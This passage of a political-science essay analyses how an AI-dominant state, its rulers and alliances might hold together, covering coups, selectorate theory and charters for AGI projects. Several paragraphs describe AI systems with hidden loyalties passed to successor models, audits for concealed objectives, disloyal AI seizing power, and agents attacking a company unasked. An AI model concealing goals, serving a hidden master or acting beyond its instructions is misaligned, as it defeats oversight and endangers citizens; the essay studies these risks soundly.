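It is hard to tell obedience from acceptance even in ordinary dictatorships. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran explained the sudden revolutions in Eastern Europe by noting that people who fear punishment hide what they think. Each person sees only the others' apparent support, so a widely hated government can look secure until a few protests reveal how many people oppose it. In a survey a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them.

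Automated surveillance might tell the regime what people really think, which would let it fix their grievances or arrest the first few protesters. But it would also make people more careful to hide their opinions from one another. Schneier on Security predicts that such systems will have "profound chilling effects" on democracy and social progress. A visitor might see no protests or political prisoners and be unable to tell whether people were content or had given up.

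The same technology could protect consent, at least in principle. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime can prevent revolutions and still let the population change the system by voting. An institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change. They give democratic control of future decisions as one example of a goal that AI could preserve. An AI army with that goal would refuse to help a president who cancelled an election, as human soldiers have sometimes refused, and would be much harder to bribe.

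Elections would then depend on how the AI was built, since citizens could no longer defend them with strikes and protests. Voters would need to know that the systems had the goals the government claimed, and that no official or engineer had secretly made them loyal to someone else.

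## Power struggles inside the dominant state

Automation could make a government much safer from its own population, but someone still has to decide what the machines do. A dangerous rival gives politicians and generals a reason to work together, and they lose that reason once the rival is defeated. The case for dominance nonetheless treats the winning state as one actor that stays united after it has defeated everyone else.

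The Roman historian Sallust thought losing a feared rival had ruined the Roman Republic. He wrote that fear of the enemy had kept the Romans united until they destroyed Carthage in 146 BC. Thirteen years later, a group of senators and their followers beat the reformer Tiberius Gracchus to death. In 88 BC Sulla became the first general to lead a Roman army against Rome itself, and by 27 BC Augustus ruled alone. Historians also point to other causes of the Republic's fall, such as inequality and soldiers who depended on their generals for land. But Rome conquered Gaul, Syria and Egypt during the same period, so its dominance survived its internal power struggles.

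### Why rulers pay their supporters

*Selectorate theory* describes every government by the sizes of two groups. The *selectorate* is everyone who has an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues call these sizes *S* and *W* in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002). In a democracy, both groups are large. In a one-party state, the selectorate may include millions of party members while the winning coalition is a few dozen generals and officials.

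The size of the coalition affects how the leader spends money. In their example, a leader has $1,000 to spend either on a public good worth $20 to everyone in the country or on payments split equally among the coalition's members. Ten members would get $100 each and prefer the payments, while a hundred would get only $10 each and prefer the public good. Once the coalition has more than 50 members, even a leader who doesn't care about the public has reason to provide the public good.

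In the model, supporters are more loyal when *W*/*S* is small, because a supporter who helps a challenger win has only a *W*/*S* chance of a place in the new coalition. Suppose a supporter receives 100 a year and values each year's payment at 90 percent of the one before. Staying loyal is worth 1,000. Switching sides is worth whatever bribe the challenger pays now, plus 900 × *W*/*S* for the years after. The bribe therefore has to exceed 550 if half the selectorate belongs to the coalition, and 991 if only one in a hundred does. Leaders do best with a small coalition that they could easily replace from a large pool.

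Automation reduces *W*. If an army and a civil service can run with hardly any staff, the leader may need only a few engineers and officials, and the theory predicts that spending will shift from the public to them. If *W* fell to zero, the leader would have nobody to pay and could keep everything.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) argued that the statistical technique behind the theory's main tests introduced omitted variable bias, so some of the effects the theory attributes to coalition size may come from other features of democracy. This criticism doesn't affect the $1,000 example, but it makes the size of the effect in real countries uncertain.

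### How dictators lose power

Selectorate theory mostly considers challengers who compete under the existing rules. Dictatorships have no independent authority that can enforce those rules, so violence can settle any dispute. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* distinguishes the problem of controlling the population from that of sharing power with allies, and its data suggest that allies are the greater danger to dictators. Svolik could establish the cause for 303 of the authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process.

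| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. By that definition, Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues carried out a coup when they removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, but the Soviet Union remained a superpower for another 27 years. The table therefore describes the risk to rulers much better than the risk to regimes.

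The way autocrats lose power has also changed. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* reports on a version of Svolik's data that runs to 2012. Coups accounted for as many as half of all autocrats' exits in the 1960s and 1970s, but that share later fell below 10 percent. The share who fell to revolts tripled after the Cold War, from 4 to 12 percent. (These are shares of all exits, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.) Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, think changes in Western foreign policy almost certainly contributed to the decline in coups. Nobody outside a dominant power could put similar pressure on its generals. If automation also made revolts hopeless, most of the remaining danger to its ruler would again come from insiders.

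A ruler who depends on soldiers to suppress opponents gives those soldiers the means to remove him. Tunisia's President Ben Ali, who had taken power from his predecessor in 1987, kept his army small and poorly equipped for this reason. With loyal AI, a ruler could have a powerful army that never turned on him. But the people who train and update the AI would then have the leverage over him that generals once had.

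Svolik separates *contested* autocrats, whose allies can still credibly threaten to remove them, from *established* autocrats, whose allies no longer can. His earlier paper, *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009), models how a ruler moves from the first group to the second. The ruler takes a little power at a time, and the allies hesitate because a rebellion might fail. Suppose their chance of success equals the share of the security forces they command, which starts at 50 percent. If the ruler takes over another 5 percent of the forces each year and the allies never consider a single step worth a civil war, their chance falls to 20 percent after six years. A ruler could gain power in the same way by replacing one department or brigade at a time with AI.

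Councils and term limits help allies notice such steps, but according to Svolik they constrain a ruler only if the allies are strong enough to punish him. In China, collective leadership constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led evenly balanced coalitions, but not Mao Zedong. After Svolik's book came out, Xi Jinping strengthened his position over several years, and in 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency.

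### How AI could make a coup easier

Established democracies rarely have coups, partly because their soldiers refuse to take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI more capable than the best human experts could remove this protection. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt such a coup, but make no claim about how many would want to.

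The simplest mechanism is an AI workforce that openly obeys one person, which can come about without anyone designing it for a coup. In one scenario, a government rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The conflict appears only when the head of state gives an illegal order. Even careful designers would find it hard to write a rule for such cases, because courts and presidents disagree about what the law is in a constitutional crisis, and an AI system may know too little about recent events to judge between them.

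A second danger is AI that seems to serve the government but secretly serves someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to create such AI, especially once AI systems do the company's research and few employees are left to notice. Each generation of AI could pass the hidden loyalty to the next, until systems that the army uses had it too. Researchers have trained models that conceal their goals, but in April 2025 the deception was basic, and it would have been very difficult to train it into a prominent system without anyone noticing.

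Detection might also improve. In one experiment, Samuel Marks and others hid an objective in a model and had four teams look for it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Auditors therefore have a reasonable chance of finding a hidden objective if a company lets them look inside its models, but a much worse one if the company's own AI is far better than theirs.

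A small group could also keep the strongest AI for itself and use it for political strategy, persuasion or weapons research while everyone else had older systems. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and a government might merge them into one project for security. Automation also reduces the number of employees within a project who need access. The paper cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, within four months of AI taking over AI research. If executives kept a new model to themselves for those four months, nobody else in the country could match them.

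The first premise of the case for dominance is that a small lead in AI grows until it is decisive. If that is true between countries, it could also be true between the leaders of an AI project and the rest of their own country. Stronger arguments for the first premise therefore give more reason to doubt the fourth, which is that the winner stays united.

### How many people does a coup need?

Suppose a plot succeeds if everyone it needs agrees to join, and each person agrees with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A plot that needs 30 people has a 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 percent, chance of recruiting them all. A plot that needs three has a 51 percent chance.

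The prize (*G*) matters too. By the challenge test, an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is greater than (*C* + *K*) / *G*. Let the cost of trying (*C*) be 20 and the value of complying (*K*) be 10, as in the earlier example of a country considering a revolt.

| People needed | Chance that all agree | Smallest prize that makes the attempt worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 59 |
| 10 | 11% | 279 |
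| 30 | 0.12% | about 24,000 |

If control of an ordinary country is worth 100 to the plotter, the attempt is worthwhile only if it needs five people or fewer. If the country dominates the world and control of it is worth 1,000, a plot that needs 15 people becomes worthwhile. Every tenfold increase in the prize allows about ten more accomplices. Dominance through AI would both increase the prize and reduce the number of people needed.

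The calculation exaggerates how well a government is protected when plotters need many people, because people don't decide independently. Officers often join a coup if they think it will win and oppose it if they think it will fail. Suppose each person agrees with a probability of 0.98 when the plot looks certain to succeed and 0.62 when it looks doubtful, and the two situations are equally likely. The average is still 0.8, but the chance of recruiting all 30 rises from 0.1 percent to about 27 percent. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI could help plotters make success look certain, for instance if most officers relied on the same AI adviser and a plotter controlled its advice.

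It also exaggerates how easy a plot with three people would be. Each person who refuses might report the others, and potential accomplices have a new reason to refuse because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, a successful plotter could replace even close allies with AI. In selectorate theory, an accomplice's chance of a place in the new coalition would be close to zero. The plotter's promises of wealth and office face the same commitment problem as Aschenbrenner's offer to China. If this lowered the chance that each person agrees from 0.8 to 0.5, a plot that needs three people would have about a 13 percent chance of recruiting them all, while a plotter who needs nobody would be unaffected.

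### Why a victorious democracy may be exposed

During the Cold War, most democracies that fell were overthrown in sudden military coups. Since then, elected leaders have more often dismantled democracy over several years, which gave voters, judges and journalists time to respond. Someone who controlled a superintelligence could end a democracy suddenly again, in what Amadori and colleagues call a "snap coup". That person might be the president or the head of the project, but might also be an engineer or outside hacker who had tampered with the system.

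The argument depends on a single system being powerful enough to overcome everyone else in the country, including people with slightly weaker AI. A democracy with several comparable developers would be much harder to seize this way, but the race discourages that arrangement. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race makes a government develop superintelligence quickly and in secret, which prevents public input. Hiding a project from Beijing may also mean hiding it from most of Congress. If the government merges its developers to prevent leaks, it loses the competitors who might have checked one another.

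### Safeguards

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards whose common purpose is to make a coup depend on many people again:

- Developers train AI systems to obey the law, to refuse to help with a coup, and to refuse to insert hidden loyalties into other systems.
- No single official commands enough military AI to stage a coup. Important orders pass through several officials, and a court may be able to veto them.
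- Governments buy military AI from several independent developers.
- Outside auditors check models for hidden loyalties, with access to their internal workings and training data.
- Legislators, oversight bodies and many employees get access to powerful AI, though not necessarily to its most dangerous capabilities.

Governments should also avoid merging AI development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Bullock and colleagues similarly recommend hybrid institutions, in which AI does much of the work but people keep meaningful oversight.

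Requiring several officials to approve an order can block lawful orders as well as illegal ones. If an illegal order needs ten signatures and each official has an 80 percent chance of signing, it goes through 11 percent of the time. Suppose each official signs a lawful order 99 percent of the time, because officials are occasionally ill, mistaken or out of reach. With ten signatures, a lawful order goes through about 90 percent of the time, and with 30 signatures only 74 percent. A government at war would be tempted to require fewer signatures. Letting orders pass with one or two signatures missing would reduce the number of lawful orders blocked, but it would also make an illegal order easier to pass.

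A leader determined to seize power could try to remove the safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues admit this but think doing so would at least alarm people who could still resist. They also expect many potential plotters to be opportunists who would act only if seizing power were easy.

### Checks in the United States

American law divides control of the armed forces. The president commands them, but only Congress can declare war or raise an army, and the Constitution forbids it to fund the army for more than two years at a time. That limit works partly because unpaid soldiers eventually leave. Robots already in service need no wages, although they need electricity, spare parts and people to maintain them.

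US military officers swear to defend the Constitution, and under military law they are expected to refuse plainly illegal orders. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused, but the third official in line carried out the order. The refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned ten months later. If an AI system had carried out the order at once, there would have been no refusals to prompt that outcry.

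The rules for military AI were not written to prevent coups. A 2023 Defense Department directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". One commander's judgment could satisfy that requirement, even if that commander were staging the coup. The department can also rewrite the directive.

The checks on AI companies are newer. When *AI-Enabled Coups* came out, no law required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and protects employees who report such dangers. But it defines catastrophes as mass casualties or enormous damage from weapons, cyberattacks or AI that escapes control, so a model's hidden loyalty would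 not necessarily count until it had caused one.

Some developers have also written rules for the models themselves. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which tells them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. It compares them to the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped such attempts before. This is close to what Davidson and colleagues recommend, but the constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models and leaves room for specialized models that work under other rules. Its effectiveness also depends on training, which does not always prevent unwanted behavior. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to.

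A government can also choose a supplier with fewer objections, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department suggests. In 2026, Dario Amodei proposed stronger legal protections against a seizure of power and independent evaluators inside every leading company. These measures would fill some of the gaps. Evaluators with much the same access as employees would be well placed to notice if a few executives had a model nobody else could use. But the companies adopted this idea voluntarily, and an executive planning a coup would have an obvious reason to withdraw.

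### A short struggle and a long peace

The same automation that makes a coup easier also protects whoever already has control. A ruler with loyal AI can watch every general and engineer, and no longer needs most of them. Svolik's established autocrats, who have eliminated the threat from their allies, are a partial precedent. They tend to stay in power for a long time, as Fidel Castro did for about half a century. When they do fall, it is usually for reasons unrelated to their inner circle. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, an uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. A dominant power would have no foreign army to fear, and automation could make an uprising hopeless, so only the ruler's own death would end the rule.

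Power struggles might therefore be intense at first and rare afterwards. Suppose the chance of a coup is 5 percent a year for 20 years, then falls to 0.02 percent a year once somebody has full control. The chance of at least one coup would be 64 percent in the first 20 years, but only 18 percent in the following thousand years.

The early years would be dangerous for the same reason Powell gives for wars between states. A general, minister or company head who expects to lose all influence within a year has a strong reason to act now. If several factions controlled part of the AI forces, the result could be a civil war with the most destructive weapons ever built. Fear of such a war might also lead the factions to agree on shared control, but they would have to reach that agreement while each could still punish the others for cheating.

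Later peace is less certain than the argument suggests, because the argument assumes that the AI is loyal. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* notes that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, which makes it easier for disloyal systems to take power. Peace also depends on whether the AI obeys a person or an office. If it obeys whoever is president, every change of president is a contest for control of the world. A ruling council would remain a contested autocracy, with each member watching for signs that another was gaining control of the AI.

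A ruler who won the struggle would have little political reason to govern well. A government facing the threat of revolution can win people over with better public services or restrict the freedoms that help opponents organize. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that its response depends partly on where its money comes from. Restricting freedoms would do little harm to a government that lived off automated industry. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) find in *Political Life Cycles* that public goods and freedoms decline the longer a leader stays in power. Their data come from leaders who could still lose office, so they are only weak evidence of what a ruler would do after a century of complete security.

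### What would survive

A state's dominance, its ruler and its constitution can each survive without the others.

| Event | Dominance | Ruler | Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful election of a new president | Survives | Changes | Survives |
| President uses AI to cancel elections | Survives | Stays | Ends |
| Head of an AI project overthrows the president | Probably survives | Changes | Ends |
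| Factions divide the AI forces and fight | May end | Unclear | Probably ends |

A measure of durability that counts only the collapse of the state would miss everything in the first three rows, while one that counts changes of ruler would class an election as instability and a cancelled election as stability. Augustus established one-man rule while keeping the Senate and the consuls and claiming to have restored the Republic. Rome remained the strongest state in the Mediterranean throughout, but the senators who had opposed one-man rule lost.

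Who controls the dominant state matters as much to people in other countries as to its own citizens. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, China would have to rely on an American promise of non-interference, and the partners in Amodei's coalition would have to trust democratic governments. Courts, elections and a free press are a large part of the reason to believe such promises. Someone who seized control of the American government after its victory would inherit its power over other countries without any obligation to honor the terms on which those countries had accepted it.

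## Whether a ruling alliance would hold together

An alliance might win an AI race, as in Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies. Its member governments could restrain one another, but they could also unite against one member, or the strongest might decide it no longer needed the others.

### When partners expel one another

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin built a model of this danger in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). It suits groups such as juntas and politburos, where no court can enforce members' promises. Each member has a fixed amount of power. Any subgroup with more than half of the current members' power can expel the rest, who lose everything and can't return. The survivors share the spoils in proportion to their power, so each wants the others to have as little combined power as possible. Members think ahead, so nobody joins a purge if they expect to be a victim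 of the next one.

A *self-enforcing coalition* is a ruling group in which no subgroup can expel the others and then remain secure itself. For example, if three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two have more than half the total and could expel the third. But the stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining power and would expel the weaker. The weaker member of any pair therefore refuses to join the stronger against the third, so all three stay in the coalition even though none of them trusts the others.

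If a member with power 10 joins, the original three have 12 of the new total of 22, so they can expel the newcomer, and they know they will be secure afterwards. None of the three will ally with the newcomer, because in a group with any one or two of them it would have more than half the power and could expel them next. If the newcomer has power 13 instead, it has more than half of the total of 25 and can rule alone.

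| Powers | Who stays |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 alone |

A fourth member is in danger while its power is between 5 and 12, and safe once it passes 12. If its AI were improving fast, it would want to hide its progress or get through that range quickly. Going from 10 to 13 would take about four and a half months if its power relative to its partners' doubled every year, and about eleven days if it doubled every month. Partners who expected this would have the same reason to act early as the declining state in Powell's model.

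When members are nearly equal in power, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and so on will hold together. A group of four splits because three members can expel the fourth and then hold together themselves. A group of seven does not split, because three members are not a majority and any larger subgroup would split again. This changes the outcome of Davidson's example of 100 equal partners, in which a bare majority breaks away and later splits in turn. Partners who thought ahead would not form a group of 51, since 31 of them could expel the other 20 and then hold together. They would wait until they had 63 members.

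Taken literally, the model makes predictions about real alliances that nobody expects to come true. If the members of each alliance were nearly equal in power, 31 of NATO's 32 members would expel the other one, and 15 of the European Union's 27 would expel the other 12.

### What the model leaves out

NATO's members are also far from equal. The United States accounts for about three-fifths of the alliance's military spending, so by that measure it corresponds to the member with power 13. It has held that position for most of NATO's history without expelling any other member.

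One explanation is that expelling a member would gain the others very little. When a junta purges a general, the others can take over his ministry and his income. Expelling Denmark from an alliance would not give the other members its wealth, and invading Denmark would destroy much of that wealth and frighten every other partner. The model also leaves out trade, which makes a partner's prosperity useful to its neighbors, trust built up over decades of keeping promises, and shared values, which Davidson thought might prevent a winning alliance from splitting again. Nor does it include legal limits on leaving an alliance. Since 2023, for example, American law has forbidden a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

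The model has no outside enemy either. NATO's members needed one another against the Soviet Union, but a dominant alliance would have no comparable rival. The Delian League, an alliance of Greek cities led by Athens, is a discouraging precedent. The cities formed it in 478 BC to fight Persia, and each contributed ships or money. Most came to prefer paying, and Athens spent their money on its own fleet. When the island of Naxos tried to leave, around 470 BC, Athens besieged it and forced it to rejoin. Thucydides blamed the allies, because they had paid for the navy that defeated them and had neglected their own.

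The model probably exaggerates how eager allies are to turn on each other today, but it becomes more realistic as the outside threat disappears and one member stops needing what the others produce. Dominance through AI could bring both changes.

### Who decides and who commands

Since 1949, NATO's members have made decisions by consulting until they reach one that all of them can accept, without voting. This rule is a custom that doesn't appear in the treaty, as FOI (2024), the Swedish defense research agency, points out. Some American senators proposed abolishing it in 2003, after the allies had quarreled over Iraq, but they failed. Any member can veto action by NATO, but a veto can't stop the United States, its strongest member, from acting outside the alliance, as it did when it invaded Iraq in March 2003 with the countries that were willing to join it.

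NATO's founding treaty binds its members more loosely than its reputation suggests. If one member is attacked, each of the others must assist it by taking "such action as it deems necessary". Any member can leave a year after giving notice. The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member or for dealing with an attack by one ally on another. The lack of a procedure for such an attack became a practical concern in January 2026, when President Trump was demanding control of Greenland and Denmark's prime minister warned that an American attack on an ally would end NATO. If the United States had attacked, other members could still have helped Denmark, but a joint NATO response would have required American consent.

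NATO owns some surveillance aircraft and other equipment but has no armed forces of its own. Each government decides whether to send soldiers on a mission and can restrict what they do there, according to NATO's *Troop contributions*. The officer in overall command of operations has always been an American, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). In February NATO (2026) announced that British and Italian officers would replace Americans at two of the three headquarters that lead operations at the next level down, which will put Europeans in charge of all three. The United States will lead the separate commands for land, air and sea.

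Großwald's *Grynkewich Details US NATO Force Model Cuts*, which relies partly on reporting by *Der Spiegel*, says Washington has also told its allies that it will make a third fewer fighter aircraft available to NATO. If Europeans fill the gap, they will depend less on the United States for conventional forces. In the model's terms, their power would rise but remain far below what they would need to balance a member that alone had superintelligence.

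The European Union does vote. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, about 80 percent of EU legislation needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, which together must represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four governments, so Germany, France and Italy can't do it alone, even though they have nearly half of the population.

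Defense works differently, because the EU's consolidated treaty (European Union, 2012) requires unanimity to start a military mission and leaves the members to supply the troops. The treaty obliges them to help any member that is attacked "by all the means in their power", which is stronger than NATO's wording, but it keeps NATO as the foundation of collective defense for those who belong to it.

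The European Union can also suspend a member's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of its values. The other governments must first agree unanimously that the breach exists, so two offenders can protect each other. Hungary promised to protect Poland this way in 2017. Withholding money worked better: in 2022 the EU froze billions of euros in payments to Hungary, which then changed some of its laws to get them back. This kind of enforcement works only if the offender needs something from the other members.

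No EU member has close to half of the union's power. Germany, the largest, produces about a quarter of its output. The EU is therefore more like the group of 3, 4 and 5 than NATO is, and better placed to keep any one member from taking over, though it doesn't have the leading AI.

### Allies without frontier AI

Neither NATO nor the EU owns a leading AI model, and American companies own most of the computing power that such models need. In 2025 NATO bought an AI system for its military headquarters from the American company Palantir. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany that the EU helped pay for, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The market analysis firm Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent of the European cloud computing market.

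In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the policy researcher Leicht argues that countries without frontier AI face a greater danger than workers in San Francisco who fear for their jobs. American voters can tax or regulate the companies that put them out of work, but the other 193 countries he counts have no such company within their jurisdiction. If AI transforms the economy, these countries may still grow richer by today's standards while losing nearly all their influence. Leicht compares them to an eighteenth-century society that missed the Industrial Revolution but kept improving its sailing ships, and might feel content until it encountered a steamship.

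He assumes that AI progress will continue and that American developers will capture most of the gains. There is more recent evidence that access can disappear. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos to a short list of users, all in the United States. When the company wanted to add more, the American government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. A later executive order gave the government exclusive access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release. The Trump administration then used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity, effectively cutting off global access to another model, Claude Fable 5.

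These events show what the American government can do more clearly than what it intends. The last one grew out of a quarrel with a company, and nobody has shown that the government meant to punish its allies. But an ally that ran its hospitals or air defense on the model would still have lost access to it. By late May, according to Leicht, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model, which they had reportedly used mostly to defend themselves against cyberattacks.

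A two-month delay may not matter much to a hospital. Leicht points out that it matters more where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading or cyberwarfare, because a system there has to match its opponent's to be good enough. He also doubts that followers can stay close behind for long. The computing power they need keeps getting more expensive, and Chinese companies, whose free models have helped others keep up, seem to be publishing less.

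Leicht thinks most middle powers would be making a mistake if they built a national alternative, although that is the natural response. A government that keeps out the best AI makes its own firms less competitive. It must then protect those firms as well, and later their customers. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and then successfully returned to world markets, but they did so while growing faster than the rest of the world. A country that isolated itself from a rapid AI boom would grow more slowly than the rest of the world.

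Leicht recommends that middle powers offer American developers sites and electricity for data centers in return for access to frontier AI. He also recommends that they defend their positions in industries that AI depends on, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory chips, and German or Japanese manufacturing. He thinks Washington would find it hard to break a data center deal, because it would lose computing power that American companies had already paid for.

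How long that protection lasts depends on how quickly the United States can replace what it would lose. Suppose Washington gains 2 a year by cutting off an ally, or 20 in total if it values each year at 90 percent of the one before. Without the ally's data centers, it loses 15 a year until it has built new ones. If rebuilding takes two years, the loss comes to 28.5 with the same discounting, so Washington keeps the bargain. If rebuilding takes one year, the loss is 15, and Washington gains more than it loses by breaking the bargain. AI that made construction faster would therefore weaken the ally's protection, even if both sides had negotiated in good faith.

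Leicht admits that none of these positions is permanent and that his strategy involves accepting technological dependence and even geopolitical submission. His advice may well make allies richer, but it does less to give them the power to say no to the alliance's leader, which they need in order to restrain it.

### The first AGI project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill, considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government without anyone planning it. It argues that if the developers can make an AI system follow a set of rules, somebody has to choose the rules. The obvious option is to give the project's governing board the final say when the rules are unclear or someone wants to change them. The board then controls the AGI and, through it, whatever systems the AGI helps to build.

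If progress is fast enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the project that built it may gain a decisive strategic advantage unless others quickly stop it. MacAskill suggests, though he calls this speculative, that the project might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, and disarm every other military without bloodshed. It could also take control of resources in space. At some point the project would decide what happens next in the world. It could give power away, for instance by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

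How likely this is depends on whether AI progress is fast, long-lasting and concentrated in the project itself. It also depends on who runs the project:

- A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force.
- A national project has no such superior. Other countries might still demand a copy of the models by threatening war or by withholding parts for making chips.
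- An international project is harder to check from outside. It would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and it could include every country in the chip supply chain.

An alliance is therefore more likely than a single country to end up governing the world. MacAskill nevertheless prefers an alliance, because he thinks autocracy would be the worst result, and partners can oppose a government that becomes authoritarian. He also prefers government to private leadership. A company's AI might obey its chief executive, or shareholders who represent a small part of society, and company boards have no experience of restraining political power.

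MacAskill gives three reasons for limiting the alliance to democracies. The United States would probably refuse to join a global democracy because it would lose so much power, and pressing for one might lead it to go ahead alone. He also thinks the gain from including everyone would be fairly small. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people adds only one more. Finally, he cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of government by a strongman or by the army, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join.

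The second reason depends heavily on counting in orders of magnitude. If we count people instead, the last step adds more than 7 billion, many times more than the first. The survey is relevant, but 31 percent is not negligible, and the members would have to remain democracies for as long as the arrangement lasted.

MacAskill wants each country's share of the votes to be fixed and roughly proportional to its size. With one vote per country, about a hundred small states would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country could seize control by increasing its population, which might be easy if digital people count as citizens. But fixed shares can become unfair, because if one member's population grows tenfold, each of its citizens has a tenth of their former influence. He acknowledges this tension but doesn't resolve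 it.

The members would have to renegotiate the first charter after a set number of years. He reasons that people will be better at designing a government for a world with superintelligence once they have thought about it for longer and have AI to help. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, to give them less reason to steal the models or attack. But he is reluctant to give authoritarian governments formal power.

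Forethought published the piece as work in progress, and its author does not plan to continue this line of research. The recommendations are "weakly held", and the piece argues only that the risk of an accidental world government makes each feature more desirable. Other considerations could still outweigh that risk. For example, a national project might be faster or more secure, or an international one might be impossible to negotiate in time.

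### Who would enforce the charter?

The three members in the earlier example have powers 3, 4 and 5. If a new AI system adds 10 to the power of whoever controls it, and the weakest member alone controls it, that member has 13 of 22 and can rule alone. Control of the AI thus matters more than how strong each member was before. The charter may still give the other two 9 of 12 votes, but they can't force the member with the AI to accept the result.

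If the AI obeys the charter, however, a vote of the board has the AI's full strength behind it, and the shares of votes work like the powers in the model. If a bare majority can change anything, including the membership, the choice of shares becomes dangerous. If the United States had 10 votes out of 22 and its partners had 3, 4 and 5, the partners could together vote it out. An American government that understood this would demand more than half of the votes, which would let it vote out everyone else.

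A higher threshold can solve the problem, though not every higher threshold does.

| Share of votes needed to expel a member | Who stays, with votes of 3, 4, 5 and 10 |
|---|---|
| More than half | 3, 4 and 5 |
| More than two-thirds | 5 and 10 |
| More than three-quarters | All four |

With a two-thirds rule, the members with 5 and 10 votes hold 68 percent of the total and can expel the others. Neither can then expel the other, because 10 out of 15 votes is exactly two-thirds and the rule requires more. With a three-quarters rule, an expulsion needs the member with 10 votes and two partners. The weaker partner would be expelled next, so it refuses to join. The members could also require unanimity, as NATO does, but then any one of them could block urgent decisions.

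If the members find a self-enforcing division of votes, fixing the shares prevents later changes that could make it unstable, a benefit MacAskill doesn't mention. But this works only as long as no member can retrain the AI, copy it, or build another that obeys that member alone. A charter written into the AI protects the alliance from political changes among its members much better than it does from the country where the engineers and data centers are.

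The members could divide physical control of the AI, a stronger version of the self-restraint that Ikenberry describes. If the system can't run without the approval of all three governments, none of them can use it against the others, which returns them to 3, 4 and 5. Somebody who staged a coup in one member state would gain only one of the three approvals. Promises to outsiders would also be more credible, since no single government could use the AI to break them. But every member would have to trust the others not to block the system in an emergency.

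The temporary charter is the riskiest of the devices, because the members would renegotiate it after AI had changed their relative power. MacAskill's precedent is Intelsat, which several countries created in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61 percent of the votes under an interim agreement, but the permanent agreement limited any member to 40 percent from 1973. The Americans gave up their majority partly because they needed stations in other countries to complete the satellite links. A country whose AI could do everything at home would not need other countries in this way.

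The United Nations is a less encouraging precedent. Its charter provided for members to consider a review conference after ten years, but none has ever met, and the five countries with vetoes in 1945 still have them. Which precedent applies depends on what happens if the members can't agree. If the alliance's charter expires, whoever controls the AI keeps control of it. If it stays in force, the members it favors can make a temporary arrangement permanent by refusing to amend the charter. The second outcome is safer for the weaker members, provided the AI still obeys the charter and not the member that houses it.

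All these mechanisms have to be in place before one member controls the AI alone, and the United States is much closer to sole control than any of its allies. For now it still needs Dutch chipmaking machines and chips made in Taiwan, so its partners have something to trade for shared control. Leicht proposes that they trade it for access to the AI instead, which is easier to get, but Washington has already shown in 2026 that it can take access away.

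## How a regime without rivals could decay

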